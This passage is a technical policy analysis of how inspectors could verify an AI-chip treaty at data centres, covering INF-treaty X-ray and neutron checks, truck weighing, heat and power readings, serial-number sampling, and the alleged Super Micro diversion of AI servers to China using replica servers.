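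Both sides could check that the Americans respected this window. Soviet staff put markers on the railcar to show where the beam had to go on and off, and could shield the rest of the missile. They also attached radiation detectors to the outside of the car, which the two sides read together afterwards. If the image went beyond the window, the inspectors had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and scan again. The inspectors had to tell the Soviet side before switching on the machine. If the machine broke down and they could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave unscanned, unless the Soviet side or an outside event had caused the fault.

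The two governments took a long time to agree on these rules. The treaty entered into force in June 1988. A year later, according to FAS, Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers still had to finish the buildings. The governments signed the memorandum on 21 December 1989, according to another chapter of the FAS history.

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but Soviet officials raised objections about magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets refused to have it scanned. By agreement it waited in an inspection building under constant American observation. On 9 March the Soviets said it would leave anyway, and opened the canister at the inspectors' request. Two more missiles left that day without X-rays,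 according to FAS. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant, and scanning had begun by the end of March, about 22 months after the treaty entered into force (calculation).

The Soviets mainly wanted to make sure that the machine would photograph no more of the missile than inspectors needed to establish its dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). Justin Lifflander, an inspector there, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel. The Americans recorded the episode as an "ambiguity" in the treaty rather than a violation. Lifflander writes that the factory faced fines for late delivery, so the delay was expensive for it too.

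An inspected state could raise the same objections at a data center, claiming that the scanner is not ready, may damage the cargo, or reveals too much. A resident team can wait a month for diplomats to resolve them, but a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules would be over in 84 hours. One possible remedy is to have the state examine a truck-mounted scanner in advance and then store it at the point of entry, as was done with the radiation detectors that INF inspectors used at missile bases. The Soviets had examined the detectors beforehand, and they stayed at the point of entry in sealed containers, in a store that neither side could open alone.

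The inspectors could also identify the missile from the opened canister, so the dispute over the X-ray machine never became a dispute over a hidden SS-20. An AI treaty could likewise require a state that prevents a scan to open the truck.

The X-ray system that the US government installed for customs inspections at the Port of Tacoma was CargoScan's "direct descendant", according to *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995). It examined 2,676 cargoes in a three-month trial.

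### Showing only yes or no

Limiting the window worked at Votkinsk because everyone knew where in the railcar the second stage would be. Inspectors at a data center would not know where in a trailer to look, so they would have to scan all of it, including cargo unrelated to the treaty.

Coarser images are one way to protect that cargo. The memorandum required any Soviet scanner at the plant in Utah to have a resolution no better than 10 millimetres. The limit could be much looser for racks. With pixels of 5 centimetres, a rack seen from the side would still appear as a block of about 21 by 45 pixels, but its trays would blur together. A server would be 18 by 9 pixels and a single card about 5 by 2 (calculation), which is too little to recognise. The detail inspectors needed would therefore depend on the treaty's threshold. Most commercial servers appear in brochures and teardown photographs,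 so their outlines are not secret. Companies that design their own accelerators have more to protect, as do military customers who share the building.

An information barrier is a device that takes a detailed measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only the result, usually as a green or red light. Neither side sees the image, and the device erases it after each truck.

The INF inspections came close to this by measuring neutrons. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their canisters emitted different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases to create a benchmark. In later inspections, a missile passed if every reading on its canister was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The rule gave a yes-or-no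 result, but the inspectors could still see the readings.

For trucks, the two sides would first scan examples of each rack and server on the treaty's list and store the scans as templates inside the barrier. At the gate, the scanner would pass its image to a sealed computer without a network connection, which would search for anything resembling a template and turn on a light. A red light would mean that the truck had to be opened under managed access, perhaps by a single inspector.

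The inspected state might fear that the box secretly stores images, and the inspectors might fear that the state has altered it to show green. For the neutron detectors, the United States had to bring three devices, and the Soviets chose one to buy and examine for 30 days. This protected the Soviets against hidden functions, because the United States did not know which device they would choose and so had good reason not to hide anything in any of them. To protect the inspectors as well, each side could build several identical boxes and let the other choose which to use and which to dismantle. But a computer that recognises images is much more complicated than a neutron counter, which makes it much harder to check.

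The box would also show green for an accelerator that nobody had scanned to make a template. Negotiators could reverse the test, so that the box showed green only for loads that matched an agreed harmless type, such as an empty trailer, packaging waste or a fuel tanker, and every other truck was searched. Unknown hardware would then show red. At ten trucks a day, the extra searches would be manageable.

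Under the neutron rule, even when every canister at a base had passed the test, the inspectors chose one for the Soviets to open. Inspectors at a data center could likewise look inside a few randomly chosen trucks after a green light, which would give them a chance of catching a rigged barrier.

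## What do weight and heat reveal?

A weighbridge measures only a truck's total weight, which inspectors compare with the weight they expected. This reveals far less about the truck's contents than an X-ray scan does, so an inspected state has less reason to object to it. Inspectors can also take heat readings of a truck at the gate or of the whole building, but these too mean little without something to compare them with.

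### Weighing a truck

A static weighbridge weighs a truck standing still on a platform, while weigh-in-motion sensors in or on the road weigh it as it drives over them. *Certification Approaches for Weigh-In-Motion Systems in Law Enforcement Applications* (Konijnenburg, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the tolerance of a static truck scale as 0.2% of the truck's total weight. Most of these scales read in steps of 10 kg. Weigh-in-motion systems for speeds up to about 50 km/h have errors of 0.2% to 2%, and those for full road speed have errors of 5% to 10%.

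High-speed sensors are less accurate because each wheel touches a narrow strip for only an instant, and a lightly loaded truck bounces as it crosses. The performance standard quoted by the FHWA, the American highway agency, allows errors of up to 10% for one type of sensor and 15% for another, and 5% of readings may fall outside those limits.

OIML, the international body for legal metrology, sets stricter limits for static scales and expresses them in scale intervals. In its medium accuracy class, a scale with 10 kg intervals may be wrong by up to 15 kg for loads of 20 to 100 tonnes when first tested, and by up to 30 kg in service.

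The next table applies these limits to a loaded truck of 36 tonnes, close to the US legal maximum, and gives the smallest removal that weighs more than the permitted error. All the figures are calculated using weights of 1.6 tonnes for a crated rack, 142 kg for an unpackaged server and 2.5 kg for a packed accelerator.

| Instrument | Permitted error at 36 tonnes | Racks | Servers | Single accelerators |
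|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static weighbridge, international limit in service | 30 kg | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Static weighbridge, US limit (0.2%) | 72 kg | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Low-speed sensor, 2% | 720 kg | 1 | 6 | about 290 |
| High-speed sensor, 5% | 1,800 kg | 2 | 13 | about 720 |
| High-speed sensor, 10% | 3,600 kg | 3 | 26 | about 1,440 |

No truck scale would register a single accelerator, which weighs 2.5 kg, a quarter of the scale's 10 kg increment. A static weighbridge could, in theory, register one server. Most readings will be more accurate than the maximum permitted error implies, but inspectors cannot know in advance which ones.

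High-speed sensors are too crude to find a few servers hidden in a full load, but they can distinguish a full truck from an empty one. An articulated truck weighs roughly 15 tonnes empty. Twelve crated racks would add 19 tonnes and sixty servers at least 8.5 tonnes (calculation), both several times the sensors' error. This could help in the hours before inspectors reach the gate, because road agencies already run such sensors for tolls, traffic data and weight enforcement. Konijnenburg and colleagues describe one on the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway in New York, which carries about 25,000 trucks a day. A sensor on the road from a suspected site would have recorded how many heavy trucks left and when. But the inspected state would own the sensor and might not hand over the record.

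### The weight inspectors expect

Inspectors can't interpret a reading of 24 tonnes unless they know what the truck should weigh. The manifest gives the cargo's weight, but a sender can lie about the contents and still declare the correct total, for example by listing a tonne of servers as a tonne of cable. At Votkinsk, too, the banned and permitted missiles left the plant in canisters of similar weight.

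Weight is better evidence when the treaty fixes the expected value in advance. The INF Treaty's inspection rules, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gave each side the right to weigh and measure each item listed in one section of the agreed database. An AI treaty could list the mass of every rack, server and accelerator model in its standard packaging. Inspectors could then check a declared shipment of one model by multiplying the listed mass by the declared number of units and comparing the result with the shipment's measured weight.

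Weighing works best on a floor scale rather than a weighbridge. A weekly shipment of the example site's faulty accelerators would weigh about 240 kg. On a floor scale with a capacity of 300 kg and steps of 100 g, the OIML limit on error at that load is 300 g in service, so one undeclared accelerator, which would add 2.5 kg, would be obvious (calculation). But if the listed mass of a package were wrong by 1%, the expected total would be off by 2.4 kg, nearly the mass of one accelerator. Inspectors should therefore weigh a few sample packages first. They would still need the error logs, because weight does not distinguish a faulty accelerator from a working one.

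Trucks that leave empty are the other favourable case, because the expected weight is just that of the truck. Its registered unladen weight is only a rough guide, since drivers, tools and fuel vary, and 100 litres of diesel weigh about 84 kg. Weighing the truck on arrival and subtracting the delivery removes most of this uncertainty. A truck that arrives at 36 tonnes and delivers 20 should leave at 16. But if the manifest overstates the delivery by 1%, the truck will leave 200 kg heavier than expected, which is more than the mass of a server (calculation). Errors in the manifest may therefore limit the comparison more than errors in the scale. Looking into the empty trailer is quicker and more reliable, so weighing adds most for spaces that an inspector cannot see from the rear doors.

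Weighing vehicles as they enter also requires the inspected state's agreement, because the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts entering vehicles from inspection. A state might agree to weighing more readily than to a search, since weighing reveals only the cargo's mass. If the state refuses, inspectors could weigh a departing truck, have the site's workers unload it, and weigh it again empty. That would take as long as a search, so they could open the crates instead.

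The same trade could make checks on private cars more acceptable. A hundred packed accelerators add 250 kg to a car. The OIML limits allow an in-service weighbridge with 10 kg steps to be wrong by 10 kg when weighing a car, so readings on arrival and departure could differ by up to 20 kg through error alone, the weight of eight packed accelerators (calculation). Passengers and shopping would cause more false alarms than the scale, and the guards could settle most of them by opening the boot. The treaty would need to include both weighings.

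### Whose scale is it?

Under the 1991 START treaty, the inspected party supplied the weight sensors at monitored exits, according to the equipment list in the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*. Inspectors who rely on such a scale have to test it. A static platform is simple to test with known weights, which OIML requires to be at least three times as accurate as the scale. Inspectors could also drive a vehicle they have weighed elsewhere onto the platform.

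High-speed sensors are much harder to test. Konijnenburg and colleagues describe how New York officials certified the expressway system in October 2023 by driving test trucks over it from 1 a.m. to 7 a.m. on two nights and comparing the readings with a reference scale. A team on an 84-hour inspection could not spare that time, and inspectors who stop every truck gain nothing from weighing at speed, so a static weighbridge at the gate is the better choice.

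Negotiators should also write down the weighing procedure. A list of START agreements published by the U.S. Department of Defense includes a separate one on how to weigh ballistic missiles or determine their weight by other means. For trucks, questions such as whether the driver gets out and whether the truck is weighed whole or axle by axle are easy to settle beforehand. If they are left open, any of them could become an excuse for delay while a suspect truck waits at the gate.

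### How long hardware stays warm

A working rack is hot, so a thermal camera might seem a good way to spot one on a truck. The heat a rack holds is its mass times its specific heat (the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree) times its temperature above the surroundings. For a GB200 rack of 1,360 kg, with an average specific heat of 0.5 kJ per kilogram per degree and a temperature 30°C above its surroundings:

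1,360 × 0.5 × 30 ≈ 20,400 kJ, or about 20 megajoules

At its full power of 120 kW, the rack produces that much heat in 170 seconds, a little under three minutes (calculation).

The mass and power come from the specifications used earlier. The specific heat is an estimate based on the rack's main metals: copper is about 0.39 kJ/kg·K, steel 0.45 to 0.5 and aluminium 0.9. Even a rack made entirely of aluminium would hold only 37 megajoules, which is as much heat as it gives off in five minutes. The 30°C is an assumption, since the chips run hotter than that and the frame cooler.

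The 170 seconds also applies to a rack cooling down if its cooling system stays on after the machines stop. The system was removing 120 kW at a difference of 30°C, and it removes less heat as the difference shrinks. The excess temperature therefore falls by about 63% every 170 seconds, leaving less than 1°C after ten minutes (calculation). Hardware switched off and disconnected in the ordinary way is likely to be near room temperature before it reaches the loading dock.

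Cooling takes longer in still air. All the figures in the next table are calculated on the assumption that each square metre of surface loses 10 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air. This is a common engineering value for convection and radiation together.

| Hardware, 30°C above its surroundings | Heat held | Time to produce it at full power | Time to cool to within 1°C in still air |
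|---|---|---|---|
| Single accelerator (H100 card) | 0.02 MJ | about 1 minute | about 40 minutes |
| Eight-accelerator server (DGX B200) | 2 MJ | about 2.5 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Full rack (GB200 NVL72) | 20 MJ | under 3 minutes | about 8 hours |

Packaging would slow the cooling, but it would also hide the warmth from a camera outside. Twelve racks loaded into a trailer straight after running, without crates, would together give off about 29 kW at first, or less than 200 watts per square metre of the trailer's surface (calculation). Midday summer sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, according to David Sailor, an Arizona State University researcher quoted by Facilities Dive. By day, a camera could not distinguish the racks' heat from the sun's. On a still night, the trailer's skin might be a few degrees warmer than that of an empty trailer beside it.

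A thermal camera at the gate would detect only hardware loaded soon after it was switched off. Under the Convention's 48-hour timetable, hardware switched off when the notice arrived would be cold well before inspectors reached the gate, so a cold truck could still be carrying AI hardware.

Inspectors can learn more from a warm crate once they have opened it. If a server's papers list it as having failed last week and been in storage since, but its heat sinks are still 10°C warmer than the air in the truck, it was probably running that day. A hand-held thermal camera is cheap and takes seconds to use, so inspectors lose little by including one in every search.

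### Power draw and cooling

Removing hardware also reduces the building's electricity use. A data center typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers. At that ratio, the example site would draw about 215 to 235 megawatts at full load. Removing 1,000 accelerators would cut the computing load by about 1.7 megawatts, and removing 5,000 would cut it by about 8.5 megawatts (calculation).

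Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among the ways to locate AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the code might make it feasible to tell from power readings what chips are computing. Detecting a removal requires less information, since inspectors only need to know how much hardware is drawing power.

Even so, a drop of 1% is hard to see because the load varies by far more than that every day. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly about eight times a day, and when a job stops, its accelerators draw less power until it restarts. Weather also changes the cooling load. If the roughly 50 megawatts used for cooling and other overheads varied by a tenth, the reading at the site boundary would change by 5 megawatts, as much as if about 40 racks were switched off (calculation). Meters inside the halls would not register these changes in cooling load, but their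 readings would still drop when jobs stopped.

Load returns after an interruption but not after hardware is removed, so inspectors should compare peak load from week to week rather than load at a single moment. A lower peak could still mean only that the site had less work.

Inspectors could remove that doubt by asking the operator to run every machine at full power for an hour. The result would show how many racks' worth of load was present without revealing any data. But if the true draw per rack differed by 1% from the figure inspectors used, they would miscount by about 14 racks, or 1,000 accelerators (calculation). Measuring a random sample of racks first would reduce this error. The operator could still defeat the test with equipment that draws power without computing anything, so inspectors would also have to look at the racks.

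No one appears to have published a measurement of how a data center's load changed when its operator removed a known number of racks. An operator could make this measurement at almost no cost while replacing a generation of hardware.

### Heat seen from outside

An operating data center gives off a conspicuous amount of heat. Sailor estimates that a good-sized one releases 2,000 to 6,000 watts of waste heat per square metre, compared with about 100 for other energy-intensive buildings. His team measured four sites around Phoenix, from 36 to 169 megawatts, according to TechRadar. The air leaving the condensers, which release the heat outdoors, was 8 to 14°C warmer than the surrounding air, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Downwind of the sites, the air was only 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average.

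If the downwind warming is proportional to the heat, removing 5% of the hardware from the largest site would change the warming by about 0.04°C (calculation), which the weather would hide. A condenser that stops is much easier to notice. Outside measurements are therefore more likely to reveal the removal of all the hardware from one hall than of some hardware from many halls, particularly if the halls share a cooling system and the remaining load spreads across all the condensers.

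Satellites can detect this heat in varying detail. The American Landsat 8 has a thermal resolution of 100 metres, so one pixel can cover an entire hall, and clouds often block its view (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). By Sailor's figures, the area under one pixel would give off 20 to 60 megawatts, and removing 1,000 accelerators would cut that by 3% to 9% (calculation). A poster by HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported air quality team, describes the use of Landsat 8 to assess data center temperatures as exploratory.

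A working paper led by Cambridge researchers used NASA temperature data and found that the land around more than 6,000 data centers warmed by about 2°C on average between 2004 and 2024 (Fortune, 2026). The paper had not been peer reviewed, and some of the warming could come from roofs and asphalt replacing vegetation. A twenty-year average also cannot show whether equipment was recently removed from a building.

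The most relevant images come from SatVu, a British company whose satellites photograph heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, and claimed that the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts were active and which were dormant. The announcement does not compare the image with the operator's records. SatVu also called the view near-real-time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from an earlier satellite whose camera had since failed, and that the company had no satellite in orbit when it published the image.

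Images released in May 2026 from a successor, HotSat-2, included one that SatVu said showed reduced operation at India's Jamnagar refinery, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*. If SatVu is right, the method can detect a partial shutdown, though a refinery's furnaces are much hotter than a data center's chillers. Thick cloud blocks infrared light and a single satellite is overhead only briefly, so a treaty body should not count on a picture from the 48 hours that matter, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors round-the-clock monitoring regardless of weather.

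Epoch AI estimates how much power a data center could use by measuring the chillers and cooling towers in ordinary satellite photographs. Tom's Hardware used the same kind of evidence to report that xAI's Colossus 2 had only 350 megawatts of cooling when the company was claiming a gigawatt (the site has grown since). Chillers stay in place when racks are removed, so inspectors at an undeclared site with no baseline inventory could compare the cooling with the hardware. If they found cooling for 230 megawatts but only 100 megawatts of hardware, they could ask where the rest is. The operator might truthfully answer that it has not arrived yet. A removal of 5% would be smaller than the error of the estimate.

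### Stopped or gone

A switched-off rack looks the same from outside the data center as one that has been removed. Neither gives off noticeable heat, and the cooling system slows down equally for both. A switched-off server that is still plugged in usually draws a little power for its management electronics. A meter on each rack might detect that draw, but a satellite or a meter at the site boundary could not.

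Operators switch off racks for many lawful reasons, including maintenance, the end of a training run or a request from the grid operator to save power. If inspectors treated every drop in power use as a removal, most of their alarms would be false. Drops are more useful for narrowing a search, because inspectors can compare the time of a drop, and sometimes the hall where it occurred, with the log of departing vehicles. If power use in one hall fell at midnight and three trucks left before dawn, inspectors would know which hall to count first and which trucks to trace.

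If the racks are only idle, the inspected state can easily show this by letting inspectors into the hall to watch the machines start. A few machines will normally fail to start. If the state says fifty racks are idle but refuses to switch any of them on, inspectors have a strong reason to insist on a count.

Removed hardware also gives off heat when it runs elsewhere. Five thousand accelerators release about 8.5 megawatts. In a building of 5,000 square metres, that is about 1,700 watts per square metre, 17 times Sailor's figure for an energy-intensive building (calculation). A warehouse that suddenly gave off that much heat would look unusual in a thermal image with 3.5-metre resolution, if someone had a reason to take one, but the same heat from a factory with furnaces would not.

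Teague and colleagues calculate how much a cluster on the seabed would warm the water around it if it gave off 200 megawatts of heat. If the heat spread through a layer of water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, a current of 0.17 metres per second, slower than most coastal currents, would keep the warming below 0.3°C, within the sea's natural variation. But they think evasion is much less likely under water than in mines or ordinary industrial buildings, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

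## Can a count and serial numbers show that hardware is missing?

Power and heat readings can suggest that a hall has lost hardware, but inspectors have to go inside and count to learn how much is missing. They need an earlier list to compare the count with, and they must be able to tell a real server from a dummy.

### From a declared list to a recount

The operator first declares every server on site, with its model, serial number and exact position (hall, row, rack and slot). Inspectors check this declaration against the hardware and correct it, and the corrected list becomes the baseline inventory. The operator then records every arrival and departure. At a later recount, the inspectors work out:

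shortfall = baseline + arrivals − departures − items counted

Suppose the example site starts with 12,500 servers, receives 40 and sends out 90. Its register should then show 12,450. If inspectors count 12,325, they cannot account for 125 servers, which hold 1,000 accelerators (calculation).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons, keeps the same kind of accounts. It calls the shortfall "material unaccounted for". The figure is rarely zero for powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. Servers can be counted one by one, so the shortfall at a well-run site should be zero.

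Registers contain mistakes. If 0.5% of the entries at an honest site were wrong, inspectors who checked 296 servers would have a 77% chance of finding at least one mismatch (calculation). Under a treaty that treated any mismatch as a violation, inspectors would therefore accuse most of the honest operators. A better rule would give the operator a few hours to find the server or its shipping papers, and count only the entries that remain unexplained. The baseline inspection would also clear out many old mistakes, and would probably be the site's slowest.

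A count alone will not reveal missing servers if the state brings in others from another site for the day of the recount. IAEA inspectors guard against this by visiting several sites in a country at the same time. Checking serial numbers is a cheaper way to detect borrowed servers, whose numbers belong on another site's list.

### Where the serial numbers are

One server carries many serial numbers, and different companies keep records of them.

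| Where the number is | Who may hold a matching record | What an inspector must do to read it | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping box | Server maker, distributor, carrier | Look at the label | Whether the box holds that server |
| Server chassis | Server maker, operator | Walk along the racks with a barcode scanner | Whether the accelerators are inside |
| Accelerator module or board | Accelerator maker, server maker | Switch off the server and open it | Whether the module works |
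| Firmware (software stored in the hardware) | Accelerator maker, server maker, operator | Switch on the server and run a program | Whether the reply is genuine |

The last row is part of the wider problem of whether a chip can prove its identity electronically. The other numbers are only printed labels, which people can remove and reuse.

Serial number labels are harder to misuse when records link them. Server makers usually record which accelerators they fitted into which chassis, to handle warranty claims. An inspector with that record can open a server and check that the serial numbers on all eight accelerator modules belong with the one on the chassis. A replica would then need nine matching labels, and someone would have to collect eight of them from inside the real machine.

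Like return authorisations for repairs, the maker's records are most useful when the inspected state does not control the maker. But even a foreign maker usually knows only the first buyer, and may hear nothing more about a machine after a secret resale. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters in March 2026 that the company gives no service or support to diverted systems, so a diverted server is unlikely to reappear in Nvidia's repair records.

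Serial numbers can also help at an undeclared site with no baseline. Inspectors could look up the numbers they found there in the registers of the declared sites. A match would show either that the server had left a declared site without anyone reporting it or that someone had copied the number of a declared server.

Inspectors at a declared site should choose positions to check, such as hall 3, row 12, and read whatever labels they find there, so that the operator has no time to prepare. If they ask to see a particular serial number instead, the operator can fetch something that carries it.

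### How many servers to check

At ten seconds each, reading all 12,500 chassis labels at the example site would take 35 hours of work, or about nine hours for four people (calculation). This would expose any empty positions. Confirming that each server is real takes much longer, so inspectors can do it only for a sample. IAEA inspectors face the same problem with fuel assemblies and drums, and have a standard rule for it. Suppose *r* of *N* items are missing or false, and the inspectors accept a chance *b* of overlooking all of them. The number of items to check, chosen at random, is about:

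*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*r*))

The reasoning is short. If inspectors check *n* of *N* items, any one false item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *r* false items stay out with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the rule. For 125 false servers among 12,500 and a 5% chance of failure:

12,500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/125)) ≈ 296

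So 296 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table repeats the calculation for other removals from the example site.

| Accelerators missing or replaced | Affected units | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 1 of 12,500 servers | 11,875 |
| About 100 | 13 of 12,500 servers | about 2,570 |
| 1,000 | 125 of 12,500 servers | 296 |
| 5,000 | 625 of 12,500 servers | 60 |
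| 1,000 | 14 of 1,390 racks | 268 |
| 5,000 | 70 of 1,390 racks | 58 |

The sample size depends mainly on the fraction of entries that are false and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 1% are false, inspectors need to check about 300 servers, whether the site has 10,000 or a million. Sampling can therefore detect large removals with little work. To find one missing server, however, inspectors would have to check nearly all of them, so sampling cannot enforce the draft treaty's 16-chip limit.

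Spreading a removal over many servers makes it easier to find, provided inspectors open them. If technicians took one accelerator from each of 1,000 servers, opening 37 servers and checking all eight positions in each would give a 95% chance of discovery. If they took the same 1,000 accelerators by emptying 125 servers, inspectors would need to open 296 for the same chance (calculation). An inspector who read only the chassis labels would miss both removals.

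Inspectors could also spread the sampling over a year. Four quarterly samples of 74 servers give the same 95% chance of finding that servers are missing as one sample of 296. But each quarterly sample has only a 52% chance (calculation), so the state might have several months to use the hardware elsewhere.

All these figures apply only if a check always tells a real server from a false one. If a check catches a false server only with probability *p*, the sample has to grow to *n*/*p*, or 592 servers when *p* is one half. With a sample of 296, the chance of finding a false server would be 77% if *p* were one half and 26% if *p* were one tenth (calculation). As with truck searches, one weakness could also defeat every check. If all the replicas come from the same workshop, they may share that weakness, and a larger sample may not help.

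### The Super Micro case

A US prosecution shows what can happen when a check has a *p* close to zero. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers built around Nvidia's accelerators to China without export licences. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

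In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", ordered the servers as if for its own use. Many were assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

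At the 2025 price of about $250,000 for eight H100s, $510 million would buy about 2,000 servers, or 34 truckloads (calculation). The true number may be lower, since some servers held newer, more expensive chips. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* spoke of "hundreds of servers".

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data center space for its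 servers.

The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in its August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. EconoTimes is a less established outlet than Reuters, and prosecutors mention only "thousands" of dummy servers in their releases. If the figure is right and each server should have held eight accelerators, the recorded servers should have held almost 17,000 (calculation). Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas in a warehouse Company-1 had rented, and that the real machines had already gone to China. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. The group allegedly organised an on-site team to set up the replicas and even arranged the team's meals, according to Fortune (2026).

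In December 2025, the US Commerce Department made its own check, a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared for the visit by moving labels and serial number stickers onto some of the same replicas and repacking them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. EconoTimes reports that the recording was made on 18 December, the day before the inspection, and that Sun allegedly posed as a law firm assistant while answering officials' questions.

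Reports differ on where the labels came from. *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) reports that workers took them off the real machines. The prosecutors' releases do not state this, and according to them the real machines had left before the inspection. The workers may have kept the labels from an earlier date, or taken them from boxes and other replicas. In either case, a serial number could match the manufacturer's records while the server it belonged to was in another country.

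### What Sun admitted, and what remains alleged

Sun first pleaded not guilty, as Tom's Hardware reported. He changed his plea on Thursday 8 October 2026, according to the Reuters report *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The charges announced in March did not include obstruction. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same date and describes the plea as part of a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The plea itself cannot date from November, because the other two reports appeared on 10 October, but a later version of the written agreement might.

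The plea is strong evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed and that Sun took part in it, but it is weaker evidence about the replicas, because the Reuters report attributes the December 2025 staging to the indictment, not to anything Sun said in court. The Justice Department has published photographs and video stills that it says show the replicas and Sun preparing them, but no jury has evaluated these images.

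Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, according to Constantin.

The judge first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026. In June it was moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that the company had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* still gave the November date in October, when it was probably out of date. In the most recent report, on 1 December, EconoTimes wrote that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027 but did not make clear whether the trial begins that day. Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

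### What tells a real server from a replica

If the allegations are true, the August count failed because the auditors apparently counted more than two thousand objects without establishing whether they were real servers. Checking a few of them properly would probably have been enough. If at least half of the 2,107 servers were replicas, an auditor who could tell real from false would have had a 97% chance of finding a replica by examining five at random. If only one in ten was a replica, examining 30 would have given a 95% chance (calculation).

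Inspectors could have learned more from four kinds of check than from a count and serial numbers. The times in the table are assumptions for a team of two, not measurements. The totals are calculated for the 296 servers that the sampling rule requires at the example site.

| Check | Replica it would expose | Replica it could miss | Time per server | One team, 296 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chassis label | One with no label or a wrong number | Any with a transferred label | 1 minute | 5 hours |
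| Weigh it | A light shell | One of the right mass | 5 minutes | 25 hours |
| Open it and read the module labels | One with an empty or crude interior | One with realistic boards and dead chips | 20 minutes | 99 hours |
| Switch it on and run a test program | Any that cannot compute | One with older, slower accelerators, unless inspectors time the test | 30 minutes | 148 hours |

Weighing works well for boxed servers, because inspectors can lift them one after another with a pallet truck that has a built-in scale. A DGX B200 should weigh 142 kg, and an empty casing would weigh far less. Inspectors need to know the server's exact configuration, because its mass varies by a few kilograms with the number of drives and power supplies. Weighing a server already in a rack is much less practical, since two people and a lift would have to take it out first.

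Once a server is open, even an inspector who is not an engineer could spot a crude replica by comparing the modules and baseboard with photographs of a genuine machine. The chips themselves remain hidden under heat sinks, which operators would probably refuse to remove because doing so can damage the module.

Switching the server on is the most convincing test. Inspectors would start it from software that both sides had examined, disconnect it from the network so that no other machine could supply the answers, and give it a calculation that only a full set of accelerators could finish in the time allowed. According to prosecutors, the Super Micro replicas did not work at all, so this test would have exposed all of them. It would also show whether a state had replaced new accelerators with old ones that still run. IAEA inspectors similarly distinguish items that are entirely fake from items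 with a part removed, and they use more precise instruments to find the second kind.

A warehouse may not have enough power for this test. A DGX B200 draws up to 14 kW, several times what an ordinary wall socket can deliver. Inspectors could choose a few servers at random and accompany them to a room with a suitable supply. That might take a day, which is a short time to spend checking hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

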